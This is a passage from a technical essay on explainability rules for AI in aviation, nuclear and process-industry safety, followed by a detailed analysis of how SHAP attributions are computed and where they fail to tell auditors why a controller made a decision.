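Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 deal with the first kind. The applicant (the firm seeking approval) lists the people other than end users who need explanations, works out what each group needs, and documents the methods chosen to meet those needs. It then has to build several functions into the system:

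- an indication of how confident the system is in its output, based on measurement or on an estimate of uncertainty;
- monitoring that the inputs stay within the operational design domain, which is aviation's term for the operating envelope;
- monitoring that the outputs and the confidence stay within their specified limits;
- recording of the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight, including its interactions with the end user.

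Much of this is monitoring and recording rather than explanation in the everyday sense. A monitor that reports "this runway image is outside the tested range" warns that the evidence for trusting the network's answer no longer applies, but it gives no reason for the answer. A landing system can give that warning even if its designers don't know what the network's inner layers compute. The recording objective produces a decision record. Only the choice of methods directly concerns how the network reaches its answer, and EASA leaves that choice to the applicant.

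The objectives from EXP-10 onward concern the end user. For each relevant output, the applicant determines whether the user needs an explanation. If so, the explanation must be clear and help the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. The applicant matches the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the timing to the urgency of the situation. The user should be able to ask for more.

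One of EASA's worked examples is a system that guides landings by camera. If such a system lost sight of the left edge of the runway 20 seconds before touchdown, the pilot could use the message "Left edge not visible, position uncertain". A chart ranking 40 image regions by their contribution to the position estimate would be useless to the pilot at that moment, although an engineer might want it later. EASA's scheme allows for both kinds of explanation, whereas a single explanation for everyone would fail either the pilot or the engineer.

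EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation given to the end user is valid, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. This goes further than the draft Annex 22, which lets a firm submit SHAP values without checking whether they are right. EASA does not prescribe a single test for validity, and devising one for a deep network is an open research problem that in effect falls to applicants.

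### An aircraft with no end user

EASA considers operational explainability unnecessary for a fully autonomous system because the system has no end user. Operational explanations let a person act on the system's output, so they would serve no purpose if nobody could intervene in flight. Engineers, certifiers and investigators would still get explanations, and these would matter more because there would be no pilot to catch a mistake.

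But people who don't operate an autonomous aircraft may still have to act on what it does. If an unpiloted air taxi turns off its route, an air traffic controller has to decide whether to move other traffic. After a strange landing, the operator's ground staff have to decide whether the rest of the fleet should fly. The controller probably needs to know what the aircraft is going to do and why ("diverting, low battery"), not how its network works, and recorded data might be enough for the ground staff. So EASA's argument holds for the explanation a pilot would have received, but it doesn't settle what everybody else should be told.

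The view also gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to remove the last supervisor from a design, since doing so exempts them from all the operational objectives. That would be acceptable only if the assurance requirements rose enough to make up for the lost human check. The argument also does not apply to most industrial plants. At Yokkaichi, for example, the operators who could stop the controller were its end users.

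EASA has begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only through aviation law, much as they now do for machinery, so EASA's rules will largely determine what the Act requires of a manufacturer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal in September 2026. A proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. This gives makers of learned flight controllers guidance to work from for the first time, although it is only a proposed revision of a non-binding document.

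### Nuclear regulators plan for failure

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It gives advice on principles and creates no new duties. The regulators mainly consider how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much autonomy it has. A program that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer needs far less scrutiny than one that could move a control rod.

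They mainly recommend applying existing nuclear safety principles and designing the plant so that it stays safe when the AI gets something wrong. Explanations can help people test and supervise such a system, but the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe) should not depend on explanations. This position is cautious and also practical, because a reactor operator would find it very hard to justify a failure probability for a deep network.

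A study by Southwest Research Institute for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in October 2024, looked for places where existing guidance fits AI badly. One type of gap was guidance that assumes a person performs some action. If a guide assumes that an operator will notice an odd reading and question it, a plant that hands the task to software has to show what now performs that check. An attribution computed afterwards would not replace it.

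### Components that nobody can fully specify

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, such as a system that shuts down a reactor when it overheats. The general standard is IEC 61508, and the process industry's own standard builds on it. IEC 61508 ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 2 means it may fail between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it.

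IEC 61508 treats worn-out hardware and faulty software differently. Engineers can use failure records from other relays to estimate how often a relay will break. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so the standard controls software mainly by prescribing how people develop it. Developers must write down the safety requirements, trace each one through the design to the code, and test the software against it. Higher safety integrity levels require stricter methods.

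A learned component breaks this chain at the first step. In the robot cell described earlier, the arm must slow down near a person, but no engineer can define a person in terms of pixel values. The training images serve as part of the specification, and no line of code can be traced to "a person kneeling behind a pallet". IEC 61508 hardly covers this problem. Its 2010 edition lists AI as a way of correcting faults and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, but a developer may still use it after justifying the choice and agreeing it with the assessor.

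ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, first sorts AI by how a firm uses it. The AI may decide or act within the safety function, only support it (by diagnosing a sensor, for example), or help engineers develop it. It may also sit outside the safety function but still affect it, or be separated well enough to have no effect. The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods that give evidence of them. Class III covers AI for which engineers cannot do this either.

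The report discusses transparency and explainability alongside robustness and other properties, so an explanation can be part of the evidence for a Class II component without having to be all of it.

The distinction between AI inside and outside the safety function matters a great deal for controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, where separate interlocks stayed active. Such a controller would probably count as outside the safety function but able to affect it, and some arithmetic shows how. Suppose that under ordinary control the reactor overheats once in ten years, and that the shutdown system fails on one occasion in 200, which is within SIL 2. The expected rate of accidents is

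0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year,

or one in 2,000 years. Now an AI controller saves steam by running closer to the limit, and the reactor overheats once a year. The rate becomes 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 per year, or one accident in 200 years. The shutdown system is exactly as good as before, but the plant is ten times more dangerous. To detect this, the operator needs a count of how often the interlocks act. Explanations of individual valve movements could all be correct and never show it.

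If the AI is inside the safety function, the obvious substitute for a specification is testing, but this takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions, a firm needs about 300 consecutive tests without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. These figures assume that the tests are independent and represent real conditions, which is difficult to arrange when dangerous conditions are rare. After retraining, the firm would have to show why the old test results still apply.

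TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements, so a firm cannot claim to comply with it as it could with a standard. A joint ISO and IEC group has been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025. It has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. Until assessors have settled requirements, a manufacturer that puts a neural network inside a safety function has to negotiate the evidence case by case. Approval will usually be easier if the manufacturer keeps the network outside the safety function, with a conventional shutdown system behind it.

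The table sets out what each regime expects and whether it names an explanation method.

| Regime | What the firm must provide | Stage | Main reader | Explanation method named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GMP Annex 22 (draft) | Features behind test decisions, and a review of them | Testing, before approval | Process experts, quality staff, inspectors | Yes: SHAP, LIME and heat maps, "where applicable" |
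| US drug manufacturing rules, as applied in the 2026 letter | Human review of AI-written documents | Before use | The firm's quality unit | No |
| EASA, EXP-01 to EXP-09 (guidance) | Documented methods, confidence, monitoring, recordings | Development and after flights | Engineers, certifiers, investigators | No: the applicant chooses |
| EASA, EXP-10 onwards (guidance) | Relevant, timely and valid explanations | Operation | Pilots, controllers and other end users | No |
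| Joint nuclear paper (advice) | Safety measures that match the AI's autonomy and the consequences of failure | Whole life of the system | Designers, operators, regulators | No |
| IEC 61508 | Requirements traced through design, code and tests | Mainly development | Safety assessors | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (informative) | Needed properties, and evidence for each | Development and operation | Safety engineers, assessors | No single method required |

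## How SHAP divides a decision among its inputs

The draft Annex 22 names SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) but doesn't specify how a firm should compute it. SHAP has several versions, and two of them can give opposite answers about whether a controller used a particular sensor. All the versions apply the same formula from game theory, but they differ in what they give the model in place of an input that the calculation treats as unknown.

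### The Shapley formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each claims the amount by which the payout rises when they join. The claim depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible order. In a game with n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

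S is a group of players that leaves out i, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. v(S) is the payout the group would earn on its own, so the second bracket is what player i adds by joining. |S| is the number of players in the group. The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/3 for joining last, and 1/6 for joining second after a particular one of the others.

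Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this rule combines:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the players gain by cooperating.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the payouts of two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

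An auditor would want all of these properties to hold for a controller. Efficiency would account for the whole decision, and the dummy property should give no credit to a sensor the controller doesn't use. Whether such a sensor actually gets no credit depends on how the analyst turns the controller into a game.

### Turning a prediction into a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payout. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. When no inputs are known, this is the model's average output. Each input's SHAP value is its share of the difference between that average and the model's output in a given case. For the reactor, the SHAP values would add up to the difference between tonight's valve opening and the average one. They apply to the policy's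 output at one moment and leave out the later rewards that shaped the policy in training.

Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values have three properties, which correspond roughly to efficiency, the dummy property and a rule that an input's share must not fall when the model relies on it more. They thought symmetry was redundant. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample. A method that always adds the inputs in one fixed order also has the three properties, but when three inputs must all be present to produce an output, it gives practically all the credit to the last. The proof works if symmetry is required as well. Their larger objection is that the proof applies only after someone has chosen the game, and different choices give very different attributions. A vendor who calls SHAP the one mathematically correct explanation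 ignores the effect of that choice.

Lundberg and Lee also asked online participants to divide credit in two simple stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, but only 2 for a patient with both. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method, DeepLIFT. This supports Shapley's rule as a sensible way to share credit in a model people fully understand. But it provides little evidence that an attribution for a large network is faithful, because nobody could say what the right attribution would be.

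LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a single case with a simple model. It generates inputs near that case, runs the original model on them and fits a linear formula with few terms to the results, giving nearer inputs more weight. Large coefficients mark the important inputs. Aas and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME explain different things. If a model predicts that a certain driver is likely to crash, SHAP divides up the difference from the average prediction for all drivers, while LIME divides up the difference from the average for similar drivers. LIME's attributions may not add up to exactly that difference, and its user has to decide what counts as "near". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the simple model also introduces uncertainty.

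### Did the controller use T2?

The reactor controller described earlier ignores its second thermometer. To keep the numbers small, suppose that each reading is a distance from its mean, in units of 5 °C for temperature and half a bar for pressure. The controller's formula then becomes

valve change = 10 × T1 + 0 × T2 + 5 × P

One night, T1 and T2 both read 85 °C and the pressure is 5.5 bar. Each reading is one unit above its mean, and the valve opens 15 points wider than usual. T1 and T2 are always equal in the plant's records, and for simplicity we assume that pressure varies independently of both.

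A reactor controller can't run with an input missing, so the calculation has to supply a value for each unknown reading. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown readings from the records without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them only from occasions that match the known readings. If f is the model, x_S the known readings, X_R the remaining ones and E an average, then

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

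conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ when T2 is known and T1 is not. Interventional SHAP uses all the recorded values of T1, which average zero, so the expected valve change is zero. Conditional SHAP uses only the records in which T2 was one unit high. T1 was also one unit high in all of those, so the expected change is 10.

| Known readings | Expected valve change, interventional | Expected valve change, conditional |
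|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | 10 | 10 |
| T2 | 0 | 10 |
| P | 5 | 5 |
| T1 and T2 | 10 | 10 |
| T1 and P | 15 | 15 |
| T2 and P | 5 | 15 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

In the interventional column, T1 adds 10 to every group it joins, T2 adds nothing and P adds 5. The SHAP values are therefore 10, 0 and 5. In the conditional column, T2 adds 10 if it joins before T1 and nothing if it joins after. With the weights from the formula, its share is

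1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 5

T1 gets 5 by the same calculation, and so does P, which makes the conditional values 5, 5 and 5.

Under the interventional method, the decision did not depend on T2. An engineer can confirm this by feeding the controller any other number for T2 and checking that the valve stays where it is. The conditional value of 5 means that T2 carried information about what the controller would do, so an investigator would be wrong to read it as "the controller used T2".

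This is consistent with the dummy property because T2 is not a dummy player in the conditional game, where learning T2 alone raises the expected change from 0 to 10. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that Shapley's properties hold for the game, although people naturally read them as properties of the model. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten measurements, but conditional SHAP still credited the other seven.

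An input can also get no credit even though the controller uses it. For a linear formula, the interventional value is the coefficient times the reading's distance from its mean, so if P had been at its mean that night, its share would have been zero. Sundararajan and Najmi regard a related effect as a flaw, since two inputs that a model treats identically can get different credit if their averages differ. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the reading farther from its mean did contribute more to the unusual output. That is a good answer for one night's decision, but finding out which sensors the controller relies on in general requires looking at many nights.

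### The case for each version

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by distinguishing the temperature in the reactor from the number that enters the software. Changing the T2 input does not heat the reactor, so there is no reason to change T1 with it. They also point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed that the inputs were independent in order to compute them. Software built on that assumption computed what Janzing and colleagues consider the right quantity, though Lundberg and Lee had meant it as an approximation of the conditional version.

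The usual objection is that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of readings that never occur, such as T1 at 85 °C and T2 at 80 °C. That is harmless for the formula above. A deep network, however, has had no training on such cases, and its output there may be close to arbitrary. Suppose that training had produced this controller instead:

valve change = 110 × T1 − 100 × T2 + 5 × P

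As long as the thermometers agree, the new controller moves the valve exactly as the original does, and conditional SHAP gives 5, 5 and 5 for both. Interventional SHAP gives 110, −100 and 5 for the new one. If T1 sticks at 80 °C while the reactor is at 85 °C and 5.5 bar, the original controller opens the valve by 5 points and the new one tries to close it by 95. Only the interventional values reveal this risk, although they look absurd as an account of an ordinary night. Interventional SHAP is therefore better for checking how a controller uses redundant sensors.

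Aas and colleagues argue instead that ignoring the dependence between inputs can produce badly wrong explanations. They tested this on simulated data with ten dependent inputs. The average error was 1.182 for the original KernelSHAP algorithm, which assumes independence, and 0.199 for the best of their own methods. However, they measured error as distance from the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and counted the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean as correct. That is the interventional answer, so the interventional version did better, as expected. Each experiment measured how closely methods matched the values it had assumed were correct, so neither shows whether SHAP should use conditional or interventional values.

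The choice can reverse an explanation of real data. Aas and colleagues applied both approaches to a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the original.

Conditional SHAP helps find indirect influences. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that relies on a legally protected characteristic through other features that correlate with it. If the shift-allocation software described earlier used workers' years of service but not their ages, interventional SHAP would give age zero credit. That would describe the formula correctly, but it wouldn't help an older worker who keeps getting night shifts. Conditional SHAP would give age some credit, showing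 that there is something to investigate.

But the conditional version is harder to compute, because it requires knowing how all the inputs vary together. When readings are finely measured, there may be no past record that matches even one of tonight's values exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that calculating directly from the raw records then gives every input the same share, whatever the model does. A firm can accept near matches, assume a bell-shaped distribution or train a second model to fill the gaps, but each option gives an auditor one more thing to check.

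Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the values of strongly correlated inputs. In the reactor example, this removes the disagreement, because both versions then give 10 to temperature and 5 to pressure. That is probably enough for the shift supervisor, but an engineer looking for a sensor fault needs more detail.

Papers use the word "interventional" for different versions of SHAP. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses it as this section does, for a version that ignores causal links between the quantities in the real world, and calls a version that includes them "causal". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a version that follows those causal links. Chen and colleagues use "marginal" instead. A technical file that reports "interventional SHAP values" should therefore define the term.

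### Choosing the baseline

The reactor calculation compared one night with the plant's average. SHAP can also use a single reference input as its baseline. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favors the average because a single reference can be arbitrary. But a well-chosen reference sometimes fits the question better.

Suppose an alarm outputs 1 when temperature and pressure are both high, and 0 otherwise. Both are high now, and both are low in the baseline. Changing just one input from low to high leaves the output at 0, so whichever input changes second gets the full credit of 1. Each input comes second in half of the possible orders, so its average credit is 0.5.

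If the baseline is instead the plant's state ten minutes ago, when the temperature was already high and the pressure was still low, pressure raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second, and temperature changes nothing. SHAP therefore assigns 1 to pressure and 0 to temperature.

Both attributions are correct. The first explains why the alarm is on when it would be off in normal running, and the second explains what triggered it just now. An operator at the console probably wants the second. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about a refused loan, where using the applicant's own age in the baseline keeps age out of the explanation and attributes the refusal only to things the applicant can change.

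A baseline made from a whole data set has the same effect but is easier to overlook. Suppose that temperature and pressure vary independently, and each is high in 10% of the plant's records. Each then gets a SHAP value of 0.495. If the firm instead uses records from a hot summer, when the temperature was high half the time, temperature gets 0.275 and pressure 0.675, although the alarm and the event are the same. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that most research had focused on computing the values and neglected the baseline, even though nobody can interpret them correctly without it.

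Filling unknown inputs with zeros is convenient but often a mistake. Zero degrees is the freezing point of water in Celsius but about −18 °C in Fahrenheit, so switching units would change the explanation. In images, zero usually means black, and Chen and colleagues note that a pixel that matches the baseline can't get any credit. If a camera system correctly rejected a vial because of a black crack, a heat map with a black baseline could leave the crack unmarked, and a reviewer might conclude that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image.

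### Computing SHAP for a large model

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of inputs. Three inputs make 8 groups, and each extra input doubles the number. The cooling networks that Luo and colleagues built had 62 inputs, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ groups. A computer that evaluated a billion groups per second would need about 146 years to explain one prediction. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten inputs. Beyond that, firms use algorithms that estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

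KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It evaluates a random sample of groups, then uses regression to find the shares whose sums best match the results. In a model with M inputs, a group of s inputs has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of different groups of that size. Individual groups count most when they contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. With these weights, a regression on every group would return the exact Shapley values. The standard version draws unknown inputs independently of the known ones, so it estimates the interventional values. According to Chen and colleagues, the estimates are right on average even with a moderate sample, but each run draws different groups, and two runs can rank the inputs differently if the sample is too small.

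TreeSHAP is for models made of decision trees, which send each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint called a leaf. A tree has a limited number of leaves, so the algorithm can work through them instead of evaluating every group of inputs. Interventional TreeSHAP gives exact values for the chosen background data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP approximates the conditional values. When a question concerns an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. This approximation can be poor. In the ten-input experiment by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP had an average error of 1.181, about the same as KernelSHAP's. A firm that expects to submit SHAP values has a reason to prefer tree models where they perform well enough, because the interventional version removes sampling error.

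DeepSHAP computes shares for small parts of a deep network and passes them back layer by layer, treating each nonlinear step as if it were linear. It is fast and gives the same answer every time for the same background data, but that answer can depend on how the network is arranged. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product of three inputs, which could represent an alarm that fires only when temperature, pressure and liquid level are all high. With a baseline where all three are low, the Shapley formula gives each a third of the credit. If the network combines temperature and pressure first, a layer-by-layer calculation gives them a quarter each and level a half. If it combines pressure and level first, temperature gets the half. Two controllers that always make the same decisions could therefore have different explanations, and checking that repeated runs agree would not reveal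 this.

Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes SHAP values report which version they used, the baseline data and the algorithm. For sampling methods, they also recommend discussing whether the estimates converged. Without those details, an inspector who finds "T2: 5 points" in a file can't tell whether the controller reads that sensor.

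## What a SHAP value can and cannot prove to an auditor

Suppose the reactor's owner files SHAP values for one night's decision, computed with the interventional method. The valve opened 15 points wider than average, and the file credits 10 points to T1, 5 to pressure and none to T2. An auditor who accepts this as an explanation will probably draw four conclusions:

- The controller relied on T1 and pressure, and did not rely on T2.
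- If T1 had read lower, the valve would have opened less.
- Anyone who explained the same decision again would get the same numbers.
- High temperature was a good reason to open the valve.

All four are true for the simple formula used earlier, provided the second analyst uses the same version of SHAP and the same baseline. None of them follows from the SHAP values alone when the model is a deep network.

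### Did the controller rely on the reading?

An exact interventional SHAP value other than zero proves that the model uses that input somewhere. The value can be nonzero only if replacing the reading with another one changes the model's output in at least one of the combinations used in the calculation. But the input may have made no difference on the night in question.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs that could describe a fault alarm for gas detectors. The alarm sounds if exactly one of three detectors has tripped, since a real leak should trip more than one. Turning on a maintenance switch silences it. Suppose the switch is off and no detector has tripped, so the alarm is silent. It would also be silent with the switch on, so the switch has nothing to do with the result. Yet the switch gets the largest SHAP value,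 0.172, while each detector gets −0.120.

This happens because SHAP compares tonight's output with the average output. If all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely, the alarm sounds in 3 of them. All 3 have the switch off, so learning that the switch is off raises the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8, and SHAP gives the switch a positive value. The detectors then get negative values because they bring the output back down to zero. These values correctly describe how each input shifts the average, but the auditor wanted to know what kept the alarm silent.

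The opposite error also occurs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two inputs, which could be a hold switch and a level sensor. When the switch is on, the output is 1 regardless of the level. When the switch is off, the output is 1.5 if the level is high and −0.5 if it is low. In the case to be explained, the switch is on and the level is high.

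| Known inputs | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Switch | 1 |
| Level | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The switch adds 0.25 to the output if it is added first and subtracts 0.25 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero. The level adds 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to the level, even though the switch alone fixed the output and the level could not have changed it. Changing versions of SHAP would not help, because the two inputs vary independently here and interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values.

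To find out how common such errors are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. In 11.90%, a relevant input got a value of zero, and in 1.90%, an irrelevant input ranked highest.

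Those percentages count a function as failing if any of its 16 cases fails. The failure rates by case are about 10%, 4% and 0.2%. Most of the functions are arbitrary patterns that nobody would train a model to compute, so neither set of figures predicts the error rate for a working controller.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four up, there are functions in which an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples to models with numerical outputs, including models whose output cannot jump when an input changes slightly.

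This definition of relevance covers only one meaning of "important". Having the maintenance switch off does make an alarm more likely, so a defender of SHAP could fairly call the switch important. But that defense doesn't help a firm whose file presents SHAP values as the reasons for one particular decision.

### Corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces these failures entirely to the payout SHAP uses, which is the model's expected output. It proposes giving a group of inputs a payout of 1 if fixing them at their present values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley formula then divides the credit as before. The results match what an auditor would expect in both examples. For the gas alarm, each detector gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. For the hold switch, the switch gets 1 and the level gets 0.

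The corrected scores also have drawbacks. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known method is fast on every large case. Computing any score that always gives irrelevant inputs zero is difficult for the same reason. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes simple changes to the SHAP software, but the resulting scores have only some of the desired properties.

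The corrected scores also discard information an engineer may want. In the reactor formula, T1 and pressure must both be fixed to guarantee the exact valve opening, so each gets 1/2. The file would no longer show that temperature contributed 10 points and pressure 5. Allowing the output to vary within a tolerance can restore some of the difference, but then somebody has to choose the tolerance. The corrected scores are therefore better suited to a small classifier that accepts or rejects a product than to a large network that sets a valve.

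### Would a different reading have changed the decision?

A positive SHAP value doesn't show that raising the input would raise the output further. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model with one input:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The input x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, and the SHAP value is +2. Because 2 is the maximum output, any change to x would lower it, though somebody who wanted a higher output might try to raise x.

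When a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, SHAP gives every input the same share of the output, whatever the readings. If two inputs read 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. But adding 1 to the first reading raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper later published in the journal PNAS, proved a much more general result. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a slight rise in pressure would make the controller open the valve or close it. The auditor sees the SHAP value and may use any rule to turn it into an answer. Specificity is the probability that the rule gives the right answer when the controller would open the valve, and sensitivity is the same probability when it would close the valve. Both are measured on the controller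 for which the rule does worst. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is the efficiency property described earlier. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

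There are also two assumptions about the model and its data. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes readings outside the range the auditor is asking about. The second is that the model could come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current reading with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition but linear formulas don't, which is why SHAP works so well for the reactor example.

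Two made-up controllers whose only input is pressure show why the theorem holds. The pressure is now 5 bar, and half the baseline readings are 4 bar and half are 6 bar.

| Pressure | Valve opening, controller A | Valve opening, controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bar | 30% | 30% |
| 4.9 bar | 39% | 41% |
| 5 bar | 40% | 40% |
| 5.1 bar | 41% | 39% |
| 6 bar | 30% | 30% |

With one input, the SHAP value is the current output minus the average output over the baseline. Both controllers have a SHAP value of 40 − 30 = 10, even though a slight rise in pressure makes A open the valve and B close it. If A instead opened the valve to 50% at 4 and 6 bar, its SHAP value would be −10, although its behavior around 5 bar would not change. The calculation does not use the outputs at nearby pressures such as 4.9 or 5.1 bar.

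This is a worst-case result, so training might still tend to produce networks for which SHAP is informative. In the first of two tests of this possibility, Bilodeau and colleagues drew a model at random from a very simple family of one-input models. The sign of the attribution disagreed with the actual direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per data set, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the slope of the output sometimes did much better on tables, but on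 images every method was comparable to guessing.

The image test used a sample of ten individual pixels, so it doesn't show that a heat map is useless for finding a whole region that matters. The results for tabular data are more worrying for a plant, because its sensor readings are also tabular, although none of the data sets came from industrial control.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the reading and running the model again, which shows more directly what a different reading would have done. A single run is enough to support the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested in the credit case, such as "had T1 read 85 °C, the valve would have opened to 60%". The statement is faithful because it reports what the controller computes.

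The method can require few model runs. Suppose that the output never changes by more than the input does, both measured on the same scale, and that the auditor wants to detect a 1% response to a 5% change. According to a formula in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, trying five random readings of one input would detect the response about 92% of the time. There would be no false alarms, because the auditor reports a response only after observing one. The number of runs rises steeply when inputs have to change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time.

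The auditor still has to decide which change to try. Lowering T1 alone simulates a faulty thermometer, while lowering T1 and T2 together simulates a cooler reactor. The two tests may give quite different results for a controller that uses both readings. The operator must also have kept the model version that made the decision, since a retrained controller might respond differently.

### Would a second explanation match the first?

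Sampled SHAP values vary from run to run, and the error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Suppose an input gets full credit in half of the orders in which inputs can be added and none in the other half, so its true value is 0.5. An estimate from 100 random orders will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. An estimate that usually falls within 0.01 of the true value takes about 10,000 orders.

Firms can control this sampling error by using more samples. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. With seven inputs, they could evaluate all 128 combinations of inputs and get exact values from KernelSHAP. With 20 inputs, they settled on 3,000 samples. A firm can also make every run identical by fixing the random seed, but that only repeats the same error. An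 auditor would learn more from the spread across ten runs with different seeds.

How a firm encodes its data can also change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they replaced exact ages with age bands and retrained the model, age moved by as many as 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. Some of this change is legitimate, because the retrained model may use age differently.

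They also kept one model fixed and changed only the data used for the explanation. For one person, replacing the exact age with the typical age in its band moved age from first place to fifth. Something similar could happen in a plant that stores temperatures in bands. If T1 read 85 °C but the explanation software received 82 °C, temperature would get 4 points instead of 10.

An auditor could catch the reactor error by adding up the SHAP values. Temperature and pressure would account for 9 points, but the valve's logged opening was 15 points above average. The same check is much weaker for a yes-or-no decision, because many different totals lead to the same answer. In the age example, both sets of SHAP values were consistent with the model's prediction.

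Redundant sensors cause a related problem. Kumar and colleagues show that conditional SHAP can give different answers depending on whether a duplicate input is included. In the earlier example of an alarm that sounds only when temperature and pressure are both high, each input got about half the credit when high readings were rare. If the plant adds a second, identical thermometer, pressure gets about 2/3 of the credit and each thermometer about 1/6, even though the alarm behaves the same way.

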